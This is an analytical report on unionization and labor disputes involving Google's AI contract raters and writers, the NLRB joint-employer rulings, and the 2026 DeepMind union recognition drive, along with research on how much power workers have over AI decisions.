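On May 31, 2023, Appen dismissed six raters who had spoken publicly about their working conditions and the risks of faulty AI products. One of them, Ed Stackhouse, had written to a Senate hearing on AI. The AWU filed retaliation charges against Google and Appen with the NLRB on June 14. Nine days later, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023), Appen told the six that they would get their jobs back with back pay. The quick reversal suggests that Appen did not want to defend the dismissals, but the NLRB had not yet ruled on whether they were illegal.

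The raters' larger gains at Appen did not last. In January 2024 Google told Appen that it would end all its contracts with the company on March 19, so Appen's raters could have earned $15 an hour for less than nine months. The Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024) estimated that at least 2,000 workers in the United States and Canada would be affected and complained that they would receive no severance pay. Google said it was reviewing its supplier partnerships to make them more efficient. Its Appen contracts supplied about a third of Appen's revenue and covered much more than one group of organizers, which weakens the case that Google was retaliating, though ending them soon after the workers had won raises looks suspicious. The union's announcement did not directly accuse Google of retaliation.

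Organizing continued at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that employed around 1,800 people to rate, label and train Google's AI. Ricardo Levario, who led a team of "super-raters" there, circulated an AWU survey about pay and conditions. According to the union's February 2025 complaint, GlobalLogic responded by banning talk about pay in its online social spaces, then fired Levario for breaking the new rule. US law protects employees' right to discuss their pay. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes a recording in which a manager encourages staff to "share memes" but says that money and benefits are not appropriate topics to share with everyone. The recording is useful evidence about the ban, but it doesn't prove why GlobalLogic fired Levario. Google replied that Hitachi employed these workers and was responsible for their conditions.

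In August 2025 more than 200 contract workers on Google's AI products lost their jobs, most of them at GlobalLogic, according to a WIRED investigation summarized by Goreja. Many workers linked the layoffs to their complaints about pay and job security. Some also feared that they had trained the AI systems that replaced them. Both explanations could be partly true, but neither is established. There is no known ruling that Google or its suppliers illegally retaliated against raters.

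### When Google must bargain with a supplier's workers

The raters' union could negotiate with a supplier, but Google could end the supplier's contract. The AWU therefore tried to make Google itself bargain, using the joint employer rule. Under the version the NLRB adopted in 2020, a company is a joint employer of another firm's workers if it has substantial direct and immediate control over essential terms of their employment, such as pay, benefits, hours or supervision. A joint employer shares the duty to bargain with the workers' union.

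The first test involved about 60 workers in Austin, Texas, who corrected data on YouTube Music for a supplier called Cognizant. They voted 41 to 0 in April 2023 to join the AWU, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. Google argued that it was not their employer, but the NLRB's governing board rejected this in July. NLRB's *Cognizant Technology Solutions U.S. Corporation and Google LLC* (2023) bases the decision on three kinds of control:

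- **Supervision:** Google wrote the detailed instructions for each task and the criteria for scoring the work, and Cognizant's managers could not change either.
- **Benefits:** Google required Cognizant to provide paid sick days, parental leave, tuition payments and counseling sessions. Cognizant already offered about 90 percent of the required benefits and added the rest for workers on the Google project.
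- **Hours:** Google and Cognizant jointly determined holidays and overtime.

The second kind of control came from Google's 2019 supplier standard, which required better benefits and so gave the union evidence that Google controlled the workers' terms of employment. The $15 minimum wage mattered less here because Cognizant paid at least $19 an hour and the board did not rely on the wage rule.

Google and Cognizant still refused to bargain. Employers cannot appeal an election ruling directly, so a company that wants a court to review one usually has to refuse to bargain and wait for the NLRB to find that refusal illegal. The board ruled against both companies in January 2024 and ordered them to negotiate. The Google contract the Austin team worked on expired the following month, after several years of renewals, and Cognizant now does the work overseas.

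In April 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the companies' challenge as moot and canceled the NLRB's order, without deciding whether Google had been a joint employer. The D.C. Circuit's opinion, *Alphabet Workers Union-Communication Workers of America v. National Labor Relations Board* (2025), calls the timing of the contract's end "troubling" but declines to treat it as an attempt to escape the case. The contract had expired on its own terms, and all the parties, including Google, had argued that the case was not moot. Separate charges, including claims that the companies fired union members in retaliation, were not before the court. Bloomberg Law's *Google Dodges Joint Employer Bargaining Order Via Court Test* (2025) notes that those charges could have relied on the canceled joint-employer finding. The NLRB would now have to make that finding again before holding Google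 liable.

Google withdrew the supplier standard in April 2024, three months after the NLRB's order. It said the change responded to shifting labor regulations, brought Google into line with other large companies, and clarified that it was not the employer of its suppliers' staff. The Alphabet Workers Union's *AWU-CWA Condemns Google for Ending its Minimum Wage Policy for Subcontractors* (2024) called this "a legal trick" to avoid bargaining. Google's explanation is not very different, since a company that is not the employer has no duty to bargain.

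Google also said that most of its suppliers operated in states with a minimum wage of at least $15, according to The Express Tribune's *Google scraps minimum wage, benefits rules for suppliers and staffing firms* (2024). That would not help people who work from home in states with lower minimums. Teresa Partain, a rater at the 2023 rally, lived in Kansas, where the minimum was $7.25. Raters had never qualified for Google's standard, but when Google withdrew it, they lost the benchmark they had used to argue for higher pay.

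The joint employer rule can therefore discourage companies from setting decent standards for their suppliers, because a requirement such as paid sick leave creates a legal risk. Still, dropping the standard would not necessarily free Google from having to bargain, because the NLRB has said that control over supervision and direction will probably be enough by itself to create that duty. To avoid bargaining, Google might have to give suppliers more freedom over how their staff work, which would make it harder to keep the results consistent.

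### The writers who tested Bard

The other joint employer case began with work on AI. About 120 writers and designers at the consulting firm Accenture produced Google's help pages. In January 2023 they were recruited to test Google's unreleased chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, by answering sample prompts and checking its responses for errors. For a short time they also had to handle obscene and graphic prompts. They could skip some tasks but risked penalties for doing so, according to Advisor Perspectives (2023). At least one worker complained to Accenture's human resources department. In February Accenture moved the work to Manila, and the American staff worried that it could move other jobs there too.

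The writers announced a union drive in June 2023, asking for better pay and the right to refuse assignments outside their normal work. In July more than 80 of them learned that they would lose their jobs, and the AWU filed a charge of retaliation. According to the Alphabet Workers Union (2023), a Google manager testified that the company's standard practice was to develop work in the United States and then move it abroad. If so, the layoffs may have had an ordinary business reason, though that would not rule out retaliation. In November the writers voted 26 to 2 to unionize.

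Accenture, unlike Google, agreed to negotiate. In December 2024 it signed a contract with the union covering about 25 workers, since most of the original group had gone. The contract guarantees the option to work from home, bans the monitoring of keystrokes and mouse movements, and gives workers six paid weeks to look for another position after job cuts. Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024) also describes a committee in which managers must consider workers' views on software tools. Tahlia Kirk, a writer on the union's bargaining committee, said this should help curb the misuse of AI.

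On April 8, 2026, the NLRB ordered Google to bargain as well. Three members of its governing board, the agency's highest level, issued the ruling in *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC* (2026). They did not reconsider how much control Google had over the writers, because the board had declined to review that question in November 2024. Google argued that it had stopped setting wage and benefit standards for Accenture in July 2024, so an important reason for the original finding no longer applied. The board replied that Google had not raised the change before the November decision and could not reopen the matter.

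Withdrawing the standard has therefore not helped Google in this case, although it might in a case that begins after the change. Google says it does not object to the writers forming a union but does not control their employment. Both sides challenged the ruling in court; the union did so because the NLRB had refused additional remedies. A random draw sent the dispute to the Ninth Circuit, an appeals court that has largely sided with the NLRB, as Bloomberg Law's *Google's Challenge to Joint Employer Ruling Heads to Ninth Cir* (2026) reports.

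### Did the raters change Google's AI?

Raters argued that their working conditions were bad for Google's products as well as for themselves. When Google assigned them to rate chatbot answers in 2023, some tasks had a 60-second limit. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* quotes one rater who described the problem as "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task". Stackhouse said that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long. A rater who can't check a medical or historical claim in the time allowed may have to guess, or reward an answer for sounding confident.

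According to Fortune (2023), Google told Bloomberg that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were only one of its methods for promoting accuracy. This limits the damage that hurried ratings could do. But Google has called raters' feedback on Search "a key part of our evaluation process", and if it uses chatbot ratings in the same way, careless ones could lead it to approve a change that makes answers worse. In the union's survey, more than half of the data workers who had an estimated time for their tasks said it was often too short for accurate work. These workers know the job well, but they also have an interest in better conditions, and their opinions do not measure the errors in Bard. A comparison of quick and careful ratings of the same answers would be better evidence, but Google has not published one for Bard.

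Google has not announced that it relaxed the time limits in response to the raters' warnings. The Accenture writers' complaints about obscene prompts did not clearly improve the testing of Bard either, since workers in Manila took over the job. The software committee in the Accenture contract is the closest the contract workers have come to a formal say over AI. It lets about 25 people comment on the tools they use at work, but it does not cover the models Google builds.

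## Bargaining rights, and how researchers and journalists judge worker power

The Accenture writers got their software committee by winning a union election and then negotiating a contract. Google's own AI researchers have never had the legal right to make the company negotiate. They have relied on letters, lobbying and resignations, which Google can ignore. Some employees saw this weakness as early as 2018, when staff learned of Project Dragonfly, a secret plan for a censored search engine in China. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes two who called organizing against one dubious project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

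Researchers at Google DeepMind in London are seeking formal bargaining rights. If they succeed, Google will have to negotiate with their unions, but British law will not require it to negotiate over military contracts.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In spring 2026, DeepMind staff who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU), a British union separate from the AWU, voted 98 percent in favor of seeking recognition. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives the percentage but not the number of votes. The result shows that the members were united, but it is little evidence of what their colleagues wanted, since they had no vote. Google made a similar point when it told Nolan, for *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026), that "there has been no vote to unionize".

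In early May the unions CWU and Unite asked Google to recognize them as representatives of about 1,000 staff at the London office. The staff behind the drive wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also wanted an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan that a seat in Google's ethics reviews, or even on Alphabet's board, could restore some of the leverage that staff had lost since 2018. The CWU also spoke of "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

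Google declined union recognition on May 19 but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. This opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that a spokesperson said Google had declined a request to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday". Those subjects do not cover any of the staff's ethical demands.

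On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent tribunal that can order an employer to recognize a union. They may have waited so long because new rules on recognition took effect only on October 30, along with a right for unions to enter workplaces and recruit. Google quickly let another union, Prospect, into its British offices, where Google employs more than 7,000 people. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that Prospect also hopes to win recognition and a say in how the company introduces AI.

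The CWU and Unite had already campaigned for recognition across Google UK. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganizations, and concerns about pay and disciplinary procedures. These complaints were much closer to what the law covers than the DeepMind staff's demands are. That campaign also reached the CAC, which published its decisions in November 2025, but Google still had no recognized union in Britain in May 2026.

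### Whether there will be a ballot

Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on December 1 that staff would soon vote on the union, and in May the CWU had also predicted a ballot. A ballot is likely but not certain, because an application can fail before a vote or succeed without one, according to the CAC's guide *Statutory Recognition*.

A panel of three first decides whether to accept the application. At least 10 percent of the workers in the proposed group must belong to the unions, or about 120 people if the group numbers 1,200, Steinhorn's figure. Most applications pass this stage, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

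The two sides then have 20 working days to agree on which workers the unions would represent. If they can't agree, the panel decides. It has to put effective management first and should avoid creating small, fragmented groups. Google could therefore argue that DeepMind is too small a part of its British business to bargain separately. Support for a union might be much weaker across a larger group.

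If more than half of the final group already belong to the unions, the panel normally has to recognize the unions without a ballot. It must still hold one if it thinks that would help industrial relations, or if there is good reason to doubt that enough members want the unions to bargain for them. If half or fewer belong, the panel must hold a ballot unless the unions withdraw or reach a deal with Google. The usual time limits add up to about 60 working days between acceptance and a vote, so a vote is more likely in early 2027 than in December.

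The unions would need only a majority of those voting to win. The organizers hope more than half of the 1,200 staff will vote, and if about half do, just over 300 votes would be enough. If the unions lose, the CAC cannot accept another application from them covering substantially the same group for three years.

### What Google would have to bargain over

According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's management argues that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. That roughly matches what the law can force Google to discuss. Recognition through the CAC covers pay, hours and holidays, plus anything else both sides agree to add. A court can order an employer to follow a bargaining procedure that the CAC has imposed, but not to accept the union's proposals.

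The right to refuse work is the ethical demand closest to an ordinary employment matter, because it would change what Google can require of each person. Google would not have to bargain over it, but if it agreed, the right could go into individual employment contracts, which workers can enforce. Agreements between British employers and unions are not normally legally binding in themselves, so a promise to the union about weapons could be almost as easy to withdraw as the 2018 pledges.

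The unions could also strike without recognition, but British law requires a lawful ballot and a dispute about employment. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked the action because the union had no dispute with the BBC over its members' employment. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that there might have been such a dispute if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing members from such broadcasts. A judge in the House of Lords later warned that demanding a contract term does not turn a political dispute into an employment one. DeepMind's staff would therefore face less legal risk if they went on strike for a right to refuse military work than if they did so to make Google cancel a contract, but neither strike would be free of risk.

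American law covers more subjects but leads to a similar result. Employers must bargain with a recognized union over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that a cleaning company did not have to bargain over its decision to stop serving a nursing home, although it had to discuss the effects on the cleaners who lost their jobs. Google could use the same reasoning to argue that its choice of military customers is a matter for management. A union would have a better case for bargaining over how the company treats employees who object, including whether it can discipline them and whether they can move to other work. The AWU is a minority union, so it cannot force Google to bargain even over those questions.

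A right to refuse would also be of little use unless staff knew what they were refusing, which is hard to know with a general-purpose model such as Gemini. The unions would therefore need Google to disclose military uses and perhaps to keep some of the work separate, which are much larger demands than excusing a few people from a project.

### How researchers explain successes and failures

Belfield's 2020 paper is an early attempt to explain why AI researchers could influence their employers. It reviews their activism from 2013 to 2019 and compares it with earlier research on expert groups and labor bargaining. Belfield concluded that the researchers succeeded because they had a strong shared culture and their skills were scarce. AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and employers found them hard to replace. Demis Hassabis had made much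 the same argument in 2019, when he advised researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disagreed with what a company was doing.

Researchers at DeepMind still seem hard to replace. Steinhorn reports that the laboratory has had no layoffs in years and that its managers worry about losing people. But this did not prevent the Pentagon agreement, and only a handful of employees are known to have resigned over it. Belfield had cited a small British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers. If the survey was accurate, AI workers' willingness to leave either faded or did not extend to this agreement.

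The paper also suggested that military AI in the United States needed the consent of the government, company management and staff. This was a reasonable reading of Maven in 2020, but by 2026 it no longer described Google, whose management signed with the Pentagon despite the objections of hundreds of employees. Belfield was more accurate about the weaknesses of staff activism, including low union membership and contracts that stopped people from speaking out. The lifetime ban on criticism in DeepMind's contracts is a clear example. Google promised in November not to enforce the ban against former employees, and Steinhorn reports that the company is now considering changes to existing contracts.

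Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum put more weight on alliances in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021). They surveyed how managers, workers, investors, the press, governments and others can influence a company's use of AI, with Maven as one of their main cases, and concluded that these groups can achieve most when they work together. This fits Maven well, since employees supplied the information and the press made it public. The Pentagon agreement is harder to explain this way, because the 2026 protesters also had press coverage and senior allies, though much less time.

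Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of cases in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. They selected 43 cases for detailed study from 87 disputes in which people had made specific demands about AI. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed over 12 cases and resolved these disagreements mainly by finding more evidence. They sorted the outcomes into four types: compensation or other remedies for individuals, changes to an AI system, wider reforms of policy or structure, and little or no resolution. Successes were often partial or reversible, like the promises that followed Maven.

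Pi and colleagues found that five things shaped these outcomes:

- how clearly protesters could trace a harm to someone responsible
- whether they had allies and publicity
- what it would cost the institution to give way, and whether it had an alternative
- whether anyone could enforce a decision
- how the protesters framed the problem

Strength in one of these could not make up for weakness in another. The British government dropped its 2020 algorithm for grading school exams within the year, because the harm was obvious and a replacement was easy to find. In Idaho, by contrast, people who had lost disability support won a court order in 2017 to replace the state's budgeting formula, but the state still had not fully introduced the replacement when the researchers wrote.

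Pi and colleagues attribute the outcome of the Project Nimbus protest to the contract's terms and Google's business interests, which fits the history of the dispute. They add that the protest seemed less urgent because the harms were anticipated rather than immediate. This second explanation is more convincing for the first letter in 2021 than for the 2024 sit-ins, when protesters believed Google's technology was already contributing to deaths in Gaza.

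These findings help explain why union recognition at DeepMind might achieve less than the staff hope. Recognition would give them a way to enforce bargaining, which earlier protesters lacked, but only over a narrow list of subjects. It would not make military contracts less valuable to Google or easier to leave. However, the study cannot show how often staff protests succeed, because the researchers chose well-documented and varied cases rather than a representative sample. They also relied on public sources, so they would have missed projects that managers quietly dropped after complaints.

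### What journalists made of the unions

When the AWU launched in January 2021, Kate Conger reported in The New York Times that its founders mainly wanted to give activism at Google structure and longevity, not to negotiate a contract. The union has done fairly well by that modest standard. It is still running campaigns almost six years later, although it has grown slowly and has not won a contract for Google's own engineers.

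Reporting from 2026 presents politics and AI as new reasons to organize. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions*, published in October, describes how Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google, kept politics out of the office until the war in Gaza began in 2023. He then joined the Tech Workers Coalition, which had run its own petition against Maven. Still, according to official figures cited by Steinhorn, only 3.7 percent of American workers in computer and mathematical occupations are unionized, compared with 10 percent of workers in other fields.

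Journalists disagree about how much power the DeepMind staff have. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and heavy spending on AI had weakened their position. Steinhorn is more optimistic and describes management as "timid" since Sofia Liguori's public resignation. Steinhorn's account relies heavily on Liguori and anonymous union supporters, who have an interest in making the campaign look strong. Both views could be right, because researchers may be hard to replace while most other staff are losing influence. Google's retreat over the ban on criticism shows that it is sensitive to bad publicity, but it gave up much less than it would by ending a military contract.

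### Objections to staff power

Critics of staff activism can point out that nobody elected Google's employees to decide how armed forces use technology. Signers of an open letter may not represent their colleagues, and a union recognized at DeepMind would also bargain for people who support military work. A secret ballot would partly answer the complaint by showing whether voting staff want a union, but it would not show that they agree about Gaza or the Pentagon, and the public would have no vote.

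Defenders of staff activism usually reply that the public did not elect Google's executives either. Companies turn down customers for many reasons, so employees who ask Google to refuse a contract are not overruling a government. Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan offer a fuller defense in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), a study of a decade of activism over AI. They found that workers claim a say on the grounds that AI systems affect them too, that they make the product, and that they know it firsthand.

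Employees' close knowledge of Google's AI is a good reason to let them raise concerns and to make managers respond. It is a weaker reason to give them a veto, because an engineer who understands Gemini does not necessarily know when military force is justified. The right to refuse work largely avoids this problem, since it would let employees withdraw their own labor without deciding for everyone else. This makes it easier to defend than the demand that Google end all US and Israeli military use.

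Another objection, familiar from the dispute over the Pentagon agreement, is that a rival will take any contract Google refuses. By the time DeepMind's managers answered the unions, the Pentagon had announced agreements with Google and six other AI companies. Staff can reply that they should organize across companies. Belfield gives an example from April 2018, when 50 researchers pledged to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons. But KAIST gave up much less by making that statement than Google would by dropping a major contract, and researchers at seven competing companies would find it much harder to act together. An individual may still have good reason, as a matter of conscience, to refuse work that someone else will do, but refusing is not a way to change military policy.

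Automation may be the most serious long-term threat to the researchers' influence. If AI can do more of their work, Google will have less reason to fear that they will leave. Union supporters told Steinhorn that this is why they want to organize now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable too. Liguori argued that systems such as Gemini need continuous maintenance and that their makers could not withstand a strike, but added that a strike was not close. A strike in London would be disruptive, but Google has staff elsewhere who could keep its products running, and automation would make that easier. If the unions now won a right to refuse work, it could protect objectors after their bargaining power had declined, but Google could still give the work to other people or to AI.
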